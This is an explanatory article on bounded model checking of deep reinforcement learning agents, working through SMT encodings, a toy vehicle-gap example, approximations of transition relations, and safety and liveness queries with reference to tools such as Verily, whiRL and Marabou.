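# Bounded model checking of deep reinforcement learning agents

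## What bounded model checking asks of a learned agent

Bounded model checking is an automated method for finding errors in systems that move from state to state in discrete steps. Given a description of the system, a requirement and a number k, it determines whether any run of up to k states breaks the requirement. Computer scientists introduced it in 1999 to find faults in circuit designs. Around 2018, researchers began adapting it to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take in which situation.

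An engineer can review a hand-written controller line by line but cannot review a neural network's weights that way. Simulation only partly makes up for this, because each run covers one sequence of situations and the fault may occur in a sequence that nobody tried. A solver query covers every situation within stated limits at once, even if there are infinitely many.

### The policy network and the loop around it

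In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy with a neural network, called the policy network. After training, rewards play no further role, and verification considers only the fixed function N, from numbers to numbers, that the network computes. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues give the example of Pensieve, a video-streaming system, in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019). Its inputs include the amount of video in the client's buffer and the download times of recent chunks, and its output determines the resolution of the next chunk.

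Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result z through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is the only nonlinear part of such a network. A ReLU outputs z unchanged when z is positive (its active phase) and zero when z is negative (its inactive phase).

A system small enough to work out on paper, the gap example, shows the pieces together. A vehicle drives towards an obstacle and observes one number, the gap g in metres. Its policy network has two ReLU neurons, with hand-picked weights:

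h₁ = max(0, g − 1),  h₂ = max(0, g − 3),  N(g) = ½h₁ − ½h₂

The output N(g) is the distance the vehicle advances in the current step. At gaps above 3 metres, the vehicle advances 1 metre. Between 1 and 3 metres, it advances half the amount by which the gap exceeds 1 metre, and at 1 metre or less it stands still.

When the vehicle advances, the gap changes, and the new gap is the network's next input. An image classifier's output, by contrast, does not affect the next image it receives. Kazak and colleagues see this feedback as the new difficulty in verifying deep reinforcement learning, because one has to reason about a sequence of network evaluations in which each depends on the earlier ones.

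Suppose the gap must never fall below 1 metre. A natural check on a single decision is whether the vehicle's own advance can reduce a gap of at least 1 metre to less than 1 metre. It cannot, because the network never moves the vehicle forward by more than half of the margin above 1 metre. Now suppose the vehicle starts 3 metres from the obstacle, and the obstacle can move up to 0.25 metres towards it per step.

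| State | Gap g | Advance N(g) | Creep of the obstacle | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | | | |

All three decisions pass the check, but the fourth state violates the requirement. No single advance is too long. The violation occurs because the network never backs away to regain the margin lost to the obstacle.

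A stronger check that included the creep would raise an alarm, because a gap of 1.125 metres can shrink to 0.8125 metres in the next step. But it would raise the same alarm for a vehicle that never gets as close as 1.125 metres. Whether the alarm matters depends on which gaps can arise from the permitted starting positions, and finding that out requires looking at several steps. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the general point that a policy can be robust at every time step taken alone and still become unsafe over a long horizon as its errors compound.

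### A solver query about one decision

The multi-step question builds on the query that verification tools already solve for a single network evaluation. That query consists of a network N, an input condition P and an output condition Q. The solver determines whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. By convention, Q is the negation of the desired property. If the solver returns SAT (satisfiable), it also provides an input that satisfies P and on which the network violates the property. If it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), no such input exists.

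*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the SAT case with a toy network of two inputs and one output. The property to prove is that the output is always positive, so P does not restrict the inputs and Q is the condition that the output is zero or less. The inputs (1, 1) give an output of −18, which satisfies Q and refutes the property.

Real queries of this form go back at least to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which examined 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and maps the positions and courses of two aircraft to an advisory. Among other things, the paper proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course. This guarantee covers each advisory on its own, but not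 where the two aircraft end up after following a series of them.

Most of the solvers behind such results are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a Boolean formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas whose basic statements belong to a background theory, in this case linear inequalities over the real numbers. A SAT engine chooses which alternatives in the formula should hold, and a theory solver, here the simplex method from linear programming, tests whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If they don't, the engine backtracks and tries other alternatives.

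ReLU networks suit this division of labour because a ReLU is linear once its phase is fixed. The equation h = max(0, z) amounts to a choice between two linear cases: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In the gap example the single-decision check becomes a query with P: 1 ≤ g ≤ 5 and Q: g − N(g) < 1. (This Q mentions the input as well as the output, and common engines accept such mixtures.) Two neurons give four combinations of phases:

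- With both neurons inactive, g can only be 1. The vehicle stands still and the gap stays at 1.
- With only the first active, g lies between 1 and 3, and the gap after the advance is (g + 1)/2, which is at least 1.
- With both active, g is at least 3, the advance is 1, and at least 2 metres remain.
- With only the second active, g would have to be at most 1 and at least 3, which is impossible.

None of the four sets of inequalities can be satisfied together with Q, so the answer is UNSAT. This result covers every gap from 1 to 5 metres without testing any of them individually.

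With n neurons, the same procedure can require checking 2ⁿ combinations of phases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as a reason why the plain encoding does not scale to large networks, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay choosing phases as long as possible. No method is likely to avoid the worst case, because the single-network problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues claimed this result, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) confirmed it after repairing flaws in the original proof. The problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

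### Searching for violations of length k

The technique for handling several steps comes from hardware verification. It derives from model checking, which searches a finite-state model of a design for violations of a requirement. Realistic designs have far too many states to list one by one, so during the 1990s the leading tools stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that represent Boolean functions. These tools could handle more than 10²⁰ states, but on larger designs the diagrams became too large for the computers' memory.

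In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed looking only for counterexamples of a particular length k. For each k, one can write a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a counterexample exists, and give it to a SAT solver. If the solver finds no counterexample, one increases k and tries again.

Biere and colleagues use a three-bit register as their introductory example. At each step the bits shift by one place and a new bit enters at the end. The new bit should be 0, so that three shifts empty the register, but an error in the design makes it 1. They write down three copies of the register, one for each moment in time, and connect neighbouring copies by the shifting rule. To negate the requirement that the register eventually empties, they add the conditions that no copy is empty and that the last copy leads back to an earlier one,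 so that the run can go on forever. The solver satisfies the formula by setting every bit to 1, which corresponds to a register that starts full and stays full.

Bounded model checking was much faster on the benchmarks Biere and colleagues used. For a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, the standard BDD-based checker took about twelve hours on the seventh output bit and had not finished the eighth after seventeen hours. Bounded model checking with their fastest SAT solver took under eighteen minutes for all sixteen bits. They had chosen circuits on which BDDs were known to do badly, so these figures do not describe the average case. Raising k step by step also helps whoever must repair the design, because the first counterexample found is a shortest one.

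For a safety requirement, one that forbids certain states, the formula has the same shape in every application. Let I(x) hold when x belongs to the initial set, the states in which a run may begin. Let T(x, x′), the transition relation, hold when state x′ may follow state x. Let B(x) hold when x is a bad state, one that violates the requirement. The query is then

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

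The formula is satisfiable if there are k states such that the first is an initial state, each later state can follow the one before it, and at least one state is bad. Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. both use this form, in which the depth k counts states, so a run has k − 1 transitions. Biere et al. count transitions, so their bound of 2 corresponds to a depth of 3. An UNSAT answer rules out violations within k states, but longer runs may still contain one.

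For a learned agent, the state x is usually the network's input. The policy network is part of T, because the states that may follow x depend on the action N(x) and on how the environment responds to it. A SAT solver no longer suffices, because it handles only Boolean variables. The three-bit register had eight possible values, while the gap can be any real number in a range. The formula now combines logical alternatives with arithmetic, which SMT solvers are designed to handle.

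In the gap example, let the initial set be all gaps from 3 to 5 metres and let the bad states be those with g < 1. At depth 3 no assignment satisfies the formula. A smaller gap always leads to a smaller next gap, so the worst case starts at 3 metres with the obstacle moving at full speed, and its third gap is 1.125 metres. At depth 4 the four gaps in the table above satisfy the formula.

### From circuits to learned agents

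Bounded model checking of learned agents builds on three papers from Imperial College London. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues modelled a ReLU network and its environment as one closed system and studied whether it could reach an unwanted state in one step, in a fixed number of steps or in arbitrarily many. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019), Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues extended the model to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They proved that, for runs of fixed length, one can unroll such a network into an ordinary one with the same outputs. They then translated the verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables take only whole values and can therefore record whether each ReLU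 is active or inactive.

The third paper, *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, gives a reason for the bound beyond computing time. It shows that when the environment can respond in more than one way, as the creeping obstacle does, the unbounded problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such system. For specifications with a fixed bound, the problem is decidable, though its worst-case complexity is very high.

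Kazak and colleagues brought the formula from hardware verification to deep reinforcement learning in 2019 with the tool Verily. They described their work as, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of deep reinforcement learning, but the claim has to be read narrowly because closed-loop checks of neural agents already existed. Verily's new contribution was to apply bounded model checking directly to systems that other groups had trained and published for video streaming, cloud scheduling and Internet congestion control. Eliyahu and colleagues followed in 2021 with whiRL, a platform whose user supplies the trained network, bounds on its inputs, the predicates I, T and B, and the depth k.

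Computer systems made a good first target because their policy networks are small. Human experts have already condensed the raw data into a few meaningful inputs, so the network needs to do less processing than one that works from camera images. Eliyahu and colleagues count 20 neurons in the scheduler DeepRM, 48 in the congestion controller Aurora and 384 in Pensieve.

Multi-step verification is still less developed than single-step verification. Marzari and colleagues divide verification methods into step-wise ones, which examine a single policy decision without its consequences, and multi-step ones, which analyze the policy and the environment together. They judge the step-wise tools the most mature. Of the formal methods in their overview, they class only one as multi-step, a technique from control theory that proves stability using an auxiliary function. They class Marabou, the solver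 that both Verily and whiRL use, as step-wise. This is correct for the solver itself, which receives one network and one set of constraints, but Verily and whiRL encode several steps in the query they give it.

The shared infrastructure is also geared toward checking a single application of a network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language used to specify problems for solvers at the field's annual competition, assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds support for several applications of the same network, which users previously had to merge into one file by hand. Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so the evidence on how far bounded checks of learned agents scale comes from individual case studies, each with its own agent and environment model.

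## Describing the agent and its environment as states and transitions

A verification tool can load the policy network from the file that training produced, but somebody has to specify the environment by deciding which variables make up a state, what values they may take, where a run may begin and which states may follow each state. According to Marzari and colleagues, multi-step verification needs dynamics that are known or can be approximated conservatively, and interpreting the resulting guarantee requires knowing what the model leaves out.

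*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) divides the constraints into state bounds, an initial condition, a transition condition and extra conditions specific to one property. It treats the first three as fixed features of the system. Eliyahu and colleagues instead tailor the initial set and the transition relation to each property. This can keep a query simple, but it produces a different model for each property. Two proofs obtained this way can be combined into a statement about the real system only if both models include everything the real system can do.

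### The gap example in full

The vehicle described so far could only advance or stand still. From here on, the gap example has a different network, which can also make the vehicle back away, and an obstacle that can move faster. The state is the gap g in metres, with 0 ≤ g ≤ 6, and a run may begin at any gap from 4 to 6 metres. The network and the transition relation are:

h₁ = ReLU(g − 2),  h₂ = ReLU(2 − g),  u = 0.5h₁ − 0.25h₂

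g′ = g − u − w, for some w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.5

The action u is the distance the vehicle advances in one step, and a negative u means it reverses. The disturbance w is the distance the obstacle moves towards the vehicle in the same step. The vehicle stands still when it is 2 metres from the obstacle. If the gap is larger, it advances by half of the excess, and if the gap is smaller, it reverses by a quarter of the shortfall.

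| Gap g | h₁ | h₂ | Action u | Possible next gaps g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

### Variables and bounds

Eliyahu and colleagues treat the network's inputs as the state and give each input a lower and an upper bound. The possible states form a box with one dimension per input, which is a rectangle for a two-input network. The bounds can be infinite, whereas Yang and colleagues ask for finite bounds on every input.

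A state must include everything the next step depends on, because T(x, x′) relates only consecutive states. Suppose the vehicle's motor responds one step late, so that the vehicle carries out the action computed in the previous step. If the state is the gap alone, the relation must allow for every action that may be pending, from reversing 0.5 metres to advancing 2 metres, so a gap of 4 metres could become anything from 1.5 to 4.5 metres. If the state also includes the pending action, the range shrinks to half a metre. For example, with a pending advance of 1 metre, the next gap is between 2.5 and 3 metres.

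Agents with memory raise the same issue. A recurrent network may respond differently to the same observation at different times because its memory, called the hidden state, has changed. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) therefore defines a run as a sequence of pairs, each containing an environment state and the agents' hidden states. It also distinguishes the environment's state x from the agent's observation o(x). For the vehicle, x could be the true gap and o(x) the reading of a sensor that registers at most 5 metres. The network would respond identically to gaps of 5.2 and 6 metres, but the next gaps would differ, so the state has to include the true gap.

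Some requirements can be checked only if the state includes a variable that the network never receives. Kazak and colleagues mention the requirement that the scheduler DeepRM start a job within a given number of steps. To check it, the state would have to include the time since DeepRM last scheduled a job. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include the network's output in each state of the congestion controller Aurora, because whether a state is good or bad depends on that output.

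The bounds apply at every step, so bounds that are too narrow silently remove real runs from the query. The bounds in the gap example remove none, since every gap between 0 and 6 metres leads to a next gap between 0 and 4 metres. If the lower bound were 1 metre, no assignment could contain a smaller gap, so the solver would return UNSAT at any depth and for any network when asked whether the gap can fall below 1 metre.

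### Where a run may begin

The initial set can describe a particular starting situation. Runs of the gap example start at 4 to 6 metres, and in the encoding by Eliyahu and colleagues, runs of the video-streaming system Pensieve start just after the first piece of video has arrived. The initial set can also be I = true, a predicate that every state satisfies, which lets a run start anywhere within the bounds. Eliyahu and colleagues choose it for the congestion controller Aurora because Internet routes change and other senders come and go, and Aurora should cope with whatever situation results.

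When I = true, an UNSAT answer is strong because it covers every starting state. A SAT answer is weaker because its trace may start in a state the system never enters.

For a safety property, I = true also makes the depth irrelevant, because any bad state that occurs in a run is also a permitted starting point and forms a violating run of length 1. In the gap example, I = true would let the solver start at a gap of half a metre and report a collision risk unrelated to the network.

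The choice makes sense when the bad states involve the neural network's response, such as a sender maintaining its rate despite heavy packet loss. The depth also matters for requirements that limit how long a behaviour may last.

### How the action and the environment produce the next state

Hosseini and colleagues split the transition relation into the agent's part and the environment's. Their function τ takes an environment state and an action and returns the set of possible next states. For a single agent without memory, this gives

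T(x, x′) holds exactly when x′ ∈ τ(x, N(o(x)))

The network is deterministic, and any uncertainty comes from τ.

The formula represents this uncertainty as a free variable, whose value nothing else determines. The gap example has one such variable per step, the disturbance w. The solver may give w any value from 0 to 0.5 that helps satisfy the query, so the search includes the obstacle's worst possible behaviour. One can also remove w and write the relation as a pair of inequalities, g − u − 0.5 ≤ g′ ≤ g − u. If w stays, each step needs its own copy, because a single w shared by all steps would describe an obstacle that moves at constant speed, and the query would exclude every run in which its speed changes.

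Free variables have ranges but no probabilities. Reinforcement learning normally models the environment as a Markov decision process, which assigns a probability to each successor of a state and action. Yang and colleagues turn this into a transition relation by letting T hold whenever the probability is greater than zero. A one-in-a-million transition then counts the same as a nearly certain one. A trace found by the solver is therefore possible under the model, but the solver's answer doesn't indicate how likely it is.

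The action can enter the transition relation in several ways. In the gap example, it enters through subtraction. In a toy system from Eliyahu and colleagues, only the sign of the output matters. If the output is positive, each of the two inputs rises by at most ½ in the next step, and otherwise each falls by at most ½. Yang and colleagues write rules of this kind as implications in DRLP, a specification language based on Python.

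A network that chooses among a few discrete actions usually has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. The transition relation then has a case for each action. For example, if the output for job 2 is the largest, job 2 is missing from the next queue. Sometimes the next state only records the action, as when Pensieve's next input includes the video resolution it just selected.

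Eliyahu and colleagues advise using only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, combined with "and", "or", "not" and implication, because almost all solvers available to them supported only these. The gap example meets this condition, but the modeller has to simplify many real environments to meet it.

### History windows

Agents often receive their last few observations instead of just the current one, since a single measurement does not show whether things are getting better or worse. Such a history window makes consecutive states overlap. With a window of three observations, a state is (a, b, c), ordered from oldest to newest, and its successor is

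(a, b, c) → (b, c, d)

The successor state drops the oldest value, shifts the other two by one place, and adds a new one. The transition relation therefore has two equations, x′₁ = x₂ and x′₂ = x₃, plus a condition on x′₃ that reflects the action and the environment's response.

Suppose the vehicle's network received the last three gaps but still acted only on the newest. From the state (5, 3.25, 2.5), the vehicle advances 0.25 metres and the obstacle moves up to 0.5 metres, so the successor is (3.25, 2.5, d), with d between 1.75 and 2.25. Without the two equations that fix the successor's first two entries, the solver could choose (6, 6, 2) as the next state, even though its first two gaps never occurred.

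Eliyahu and colleagues point out that the equations also shrink the search. Five consecutive states with a window of three contain 15 values, but each state after the first adds only one new value, so only 7 can be chosen freely. Aurora's window holds ten observations of three statistics each, so five states contain 150 values, of which at most 42 are independent.

The shift applies only after the run begins. The first window contains observations from before the run, and no copy of the network is used to check whether the agent's own actions could have produced them. Under I = true, the three-gap vehicle could start in (6, 6, 1), although a gap of 6 metres always shrinks to between 3.5 and 4 metres in one step. Extra constraints in the initial set can exclude such histories. In the gap example, they would require the second gap to be a possible successor of the first, and the third a possible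 successor of the second, which takes two more copies of the network.

### Relations that allow too much or too little

When the environment's exact behaviour is too complicated to encode, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, a transition relation that allows every real transition and possibly some unreal ones. If no run it allows contains a violation, no real run does either. A SAT answer, however, may depend on a transition that can't happen, which makes the trace spurious, and telling spurious traces from real ones takes further work. An under-approximation allows only real transitions but leaves some out, so every trace it yields is real, but an UNSAT answer rules out violations only in the runs that remain.

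The gap example shows both errors. If the gap starts at 4 metres and the obstacle moves at full speed, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and then 1.75 metres, and no permitted start leads to a smaller third gap. Under the exact relation, the query whether the gap can fall below 1.5 metres within three states is therefore UNSAT. If a cautious modeller lets w range up to 1, the gaps 4, 2 and 1 satisfy the query and the answer becomes SAT, although the real obstacle is too slow to cause this.

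Suppose the modeller checks whether the gap can fall below 2 metres but fixes w at 0 because the obstacle usually stands still. From 4 metres, the gap then shrinks to 3, 2.5 and 2.25 metres and never reaches 2, so the solver returns UNSAT at every depth. But the exact relation allows a violation in the third state.

| Transition relation | What SAT is worth | What UNSAT is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A real violation | No violation within k states |
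| Over-approximation | A possible violation, which may be spurious | No violation within k states |
| Under-approximation | A real violation | No violation among the runs included; others may exist |
| Some real transitions missing, some unreal ones added | A possible violation, which may be spurious | No violation among the runs included; others may exist |

The table assumes that the rest of the model is exact. A set of initial states that is too large has the same effect as a transition relation that allows extra transitions, and a set that is too small has the same effect as a relation that omits some.

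Over-approximations can also simplify an exact query. whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues' successor to whiRL, lets the user remove inputs that seem irrelevant to a property. Each state of the simplified system stands for many original states that differ only in the removed inputs. The simplified system has a transition from one state to another if the original system has a transition between any of the states they stand for. If the property holds in the simplified system, it also holds in the original and does not depend on the removed inputs. If the simplified query yields a spurious trace, whiRL 2.0 returns to the original query.

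A transition relation that is too permissive makes a multi-step check pointless. If any state may follow any other, the copies of the network no longer affect each other, and the query reduces to separate checks of single decisions. Even moderate slack causes an error that grows with each step. With w up to 0.5, the smallest gaps reachable from 4 metres are 2.5, 1.75 and about 1.31 metres after one, two and three steps. With w up to 1, they are 2, 1 and 0.25 metres, so the error grows from 0.5 to more than 1 metre. Marzari and colleagues describe similar growth in methods that compute a set enclosing the reachable states at each step.

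### Fixing the inputs that a solver cannot relate

Kazak and colleagues encountered a nonlinear constraint when they encoded Pensieve. Its inputs include the download times of recent video chunks and the network throughput during each download. Throughput multiplied by download time should equal the chunk's size, but their solver, Marabou, could not express a product of two variables. Leaving the constraint out would have allowed histories in which large chunks arrive instantly over a slow connection.

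As a workaround, they replaced one query with 160. Each query fixed all the download times in the history and limited the throughputs to a realistic range for those times. A query took 40 seconds on average, and the full set took 100 minutes for each of the two properties they checked. They acknowledged that this did not cover all possible download times, but it covered enough to find many counterexamples.

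Fixing the download times is an under-approximation, because it excludes real histories whose times are not among the 160 choices. Even if all 160 queries had returned UNSAT, the property could still have failed for other download times. The encoding also over-approximates, because the throughput in each query could take any value in its range, including values that don't match the size of any actual chunk. Strictly speaking, it belongs in the last row of the table, and a counterexample needs to be checked to confirm that its throughputs and download times are consistent.

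Amir and colleagues later tied the two quantities more closely by computing the throughput from the chunk size and the download time. They varied the download time from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. This removes the mismatch but leaves gaps between the steps. UNSAT answers for 4.0 and 4.1 seconds do not formally cover a download that takes 4.05 seconds.

Short intervals would close these gaps. If a chunk of 2 megabytes takes between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, its throughput lies between about 0.488 and 0.5 megabytes per second. These bounds are linear, and together with those for neighbouring intervals they would cover every download time in the range. They would also allow some combinations of time and throughput that cannot occur, so the result would be an over-approximation, and UNSAT would count as a proof. Hosseini and colleagues assume more generally that linear constraints can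 approximate a nonlinear system as precisely as desired. To be safe, the constraints also have to enclose the true behaviour, or there may be a violation just outside them despite an UNSAT answer.

### Changes to the policy itself

The agent may also need simplifying. whiRL handles only deterministic policies, but Pensieve and DeepRM originally output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities. Eliyahu and colleagues made Pensieve deterministic by always choosing the resolution whose output neuron had the highest value, and for DeepRM they trained a deterministic variant.

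They defend the focus on deterministic policies by pointing out that every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. This is true, but the most probable action of a trained random policy isn't necessarily the optimal one, and an agent that always picks that action may behave differently from the original. Suppose the original agent picks one action with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 in each of five consecutive decisions. The deterministic version picks the first action every time, but the original does so in only about 8 percent of runs (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078), so a proof about the deterministic version doesn't cover the other 92 percent.

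Making an agent deterministic can also make it behave worse. Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness may keep an imperfect agent from getting stuck, so a deterministic version may stay trapped in a situation that the original would soon leave.

One could avoid the replacement by treating the agent's choice as another free variable and letting the solver pick any action with a positive probability. This would over-approximate the random policy. But a typical output layer gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the solver could pick any action regardless of the network's output. Requiring a minimum probability, say 1 percent, would make the network's output matter again, but would ignore rarer actions.

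Marabou did not support the activation function used in Aurora or in Custard, an earlier congestion controller that Kazak and colleagues examined. Both used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. In both cases the researchers replaced it with ReLU, retrained the network, and reported that it earned rewards similar to the original's.

Similar rewards are weak evidence of similar behaviour, because the reward averages over the situations that occur in training, while a solver searches all the situations the model permits. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until all earned about the same reward, and then determined under which poor network conditions each copy failed to slow down. In some copies, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest values of one statistic in the window, and in others on the values themselves. Since neural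 networks with the same architecture can differ this much, a similar reward is not enough to justify substituting a ReLU network for a hyperbolic-tangent network.

The result therefore applies to the altered agent. Eliyahu and colleagues warn that their negative results apply to variants of the three systems they studied. One way to narrow the difference is to deploy the version that passed the check. Another is to keep the original network and enclose each hyperbolic tangent between piecewise-linear bounds. The model is then an over-approximation, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the original.

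Deployed systems may also contain hand-written rules that override the network when its output looks unreasonable. If the model omits these rules, a violation found in it may never occur in the full system. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the transition relation. In the gap example, a rule that makes the vehicle reverse by half a metre whenever the gap is less than 1 metre would replace u with −0.5 in those states. The obstacle could then hold the gap steady by moving at full speed, but could not reduce it further.

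## Writing the negation of the property

The initial set and the transition relation determine which runs are possible. Adding the negation of the property to the query leaves only the runs that violate the property.

A property must hold on every run, whereas a solver looks for a single assignment. If the query contained the property itself, SAT would mean only that some run behaves well. In the gap example, suppose the gap must stay above 1.4 metres. The run 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 meets this requirement, and the run 4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.3125 breaks it. A query for a good run would return SAT even though the bad run exists. Because "all runs satisfy φ" is equivalent to "no run satisfies ¬φ", the engineer searches for a run that satisfies ¬φ and hopes for UNSAT.

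Let Run(x₁, …, xₖ) stand for the constraints from I and T, which are the same for every property. The remaining constraints depend on the kind of property.

### Safety and liveness

The usual classification distinguishes safety properties, under which something bad never happens, from liveness properties, under which something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

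σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β : σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for any infinite sequence of states. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α still has a continuation that satisfies P:

∀α ∃β : αβ ∈ P

The system need not be able to produce the continuation β, so the classification depends only on the requirement. "The gap eventually falls below 2 metres" is a liveness property even for a vehicle that always stops at 3 metres, because appending a gap of 1 metre to any finite sequence satisfies it.

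Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, an engineer may want the gap to fall below 2 metres at some point but always stay above 1.4 metres. A run violates this property if it violates either part, so the engineer can send the solver a separate query for each.

A finite run can refute a safety property but cannot by itself refute a liveness property, since the good event might still come later. A bounded query contains only finitely many states, so it needs an extra condition to represent a run that goes on forever without the good event.

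### A bad state somewhere in the run

For a safety property that forbids certain states, the full query is the one from hardware verification:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

For the property "the gap stays above 1.4 metres", B(g) is g ≤ 1.4. At depth 3 the query is unsatisfiable, because the smallest possible third gap is 1.75 metres. At depth 4 the run 4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.3125 satisfies the query.

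A simpler variant tests only the last state, replacing the disjunction with B(xₖ). This is enough if the engineer solves the query at every depth from 1 to k, because the query at depth 3, for example, detects a violation in the third state. It is also enough at a single depth if every bad state has a bad successor, so that a violation can last until the end of the run. The gap example meets this condition because, when the gap is 1.4 metres or less and the obstacle moves at full speed, the next gap is three quarters of the current one.

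Without such persistence, the variant can miss violations. If the obstacle stood still and a run could start at 1 metre, the gaps would be 1, 1.25 and 1.4375 metres. Testing only the third state would reveal no violation, although the first two states are bad.

Akintunde and colleagues checked whether two aircraft would be more than 100 feet apart in altitude after exactly k seconds, for each k from 1 to 6. In the steepest descent they examined, the upper aircraft spent four of those seconds in the unsafe region and then left it, so checking only the sixth second would have missed the violation.

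The disjunction can miss violations when runs can end. The query at depth k requires k linked states, so for k > 3 it misses a violation in the third state if that state has no successor, for instance because the model stops at a collision. Raising the depth one step at a time avoids this problem too.

### No good state before the deadline

Some requirements set a deadline: a good state, described by a predicate G, has to occur within n transitions. A run misses the deadline if none of its first n + 1 states is good. With k = n + 1, the query is

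Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

One example is the requirement that the gap fall below 3 metres within n transitions. For n = 2, a run with gaps of 6, 4 and 3 metres violates it. For n = 3, no run does, because the fourth gap is at most 2.5 metres. The resulting UNSAT answer is a complete proof, because states after the fourth cannot affect the requirement.

The run 6, 4, 3 is the only counterexample for n = 2. If the requirement were "3 metres or less" instead of "below 3 metres", the third state would be good and the answer would be UNSAT. Solvers can't always make this distinction. The mixed-integer solver that Akintunde and colleagues use does not support strict inequalities and by default tolerates an error of 10⁻⁶ in each constraint. They therefore allow only strict inequalities in the specification, which become non-strict when negated. To require that a quantity be at least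 c, the user has to write that it is greater than c − ε for some small ε, which is slightly weaker.

Counting can also cause errors, because a deadline of n transitions involves n + 1 states and conventions differ on whether the initial state counts. Hosseini and colleagues define bounded "eventually" with the count starting after the first transition, so a run that is good only in its initial state misses the deadline.

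Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a deadline is a safety property, because once four states have passed without a gap below 3 metres, no continuation can make the run meet the deadline. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) similarly observes that, in real-time systems, a promise that something good will happen within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety", whereas a promise that it will happen eventually is classical liveness.

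Eliyahu and colleagues define safety more narrowly in the whiRL paper, where a violation has to contain a state that is bad on its own. The run 6, 4, 3 has no such state, since the gap of 3 metres is a problem only because no smaller gap came before it. A counter in the state, like the one that DeepRM's scheduling deadline needs, makes the deadline fit the narrower definition, because a state is then bad if the number of states before the first good one has reached k. Kazak and colleagues accordingly classify the DeepRM deadline as a safety property.

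### A run that returns to an earlier state

For a liveness property without a deadline, the query looks for a finite run that the system can repeat forever:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

If the last state equals an earlier one, the system can repeat the steps between them indefinitely. Since none of the states is good, the resulting infinite run violates the property. Hosseini and colleagues call such a run a lasso because it has a straight part that leads into a loop.

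"The gap eventually falls below 2 metres" fails at depth 4:

| State | Gap g | Advance u | Obstacle's movement w | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | | | |

The vehicle stops when the gap is exactly 2 metres, and if the obstacle does not move either, the gap never changes again. No shorter run satisfies the query, because the gap shrinks at every step while it is above 2 metres. Only a gap of exactly 2 metres can therefore repeat, and no run reaches it before the third state. The formulation by Biere and colleagues, in which the last state has a transition back to an earlier one, would find this loop at depth 3, because it doesn't need a second copy of the repeated state.

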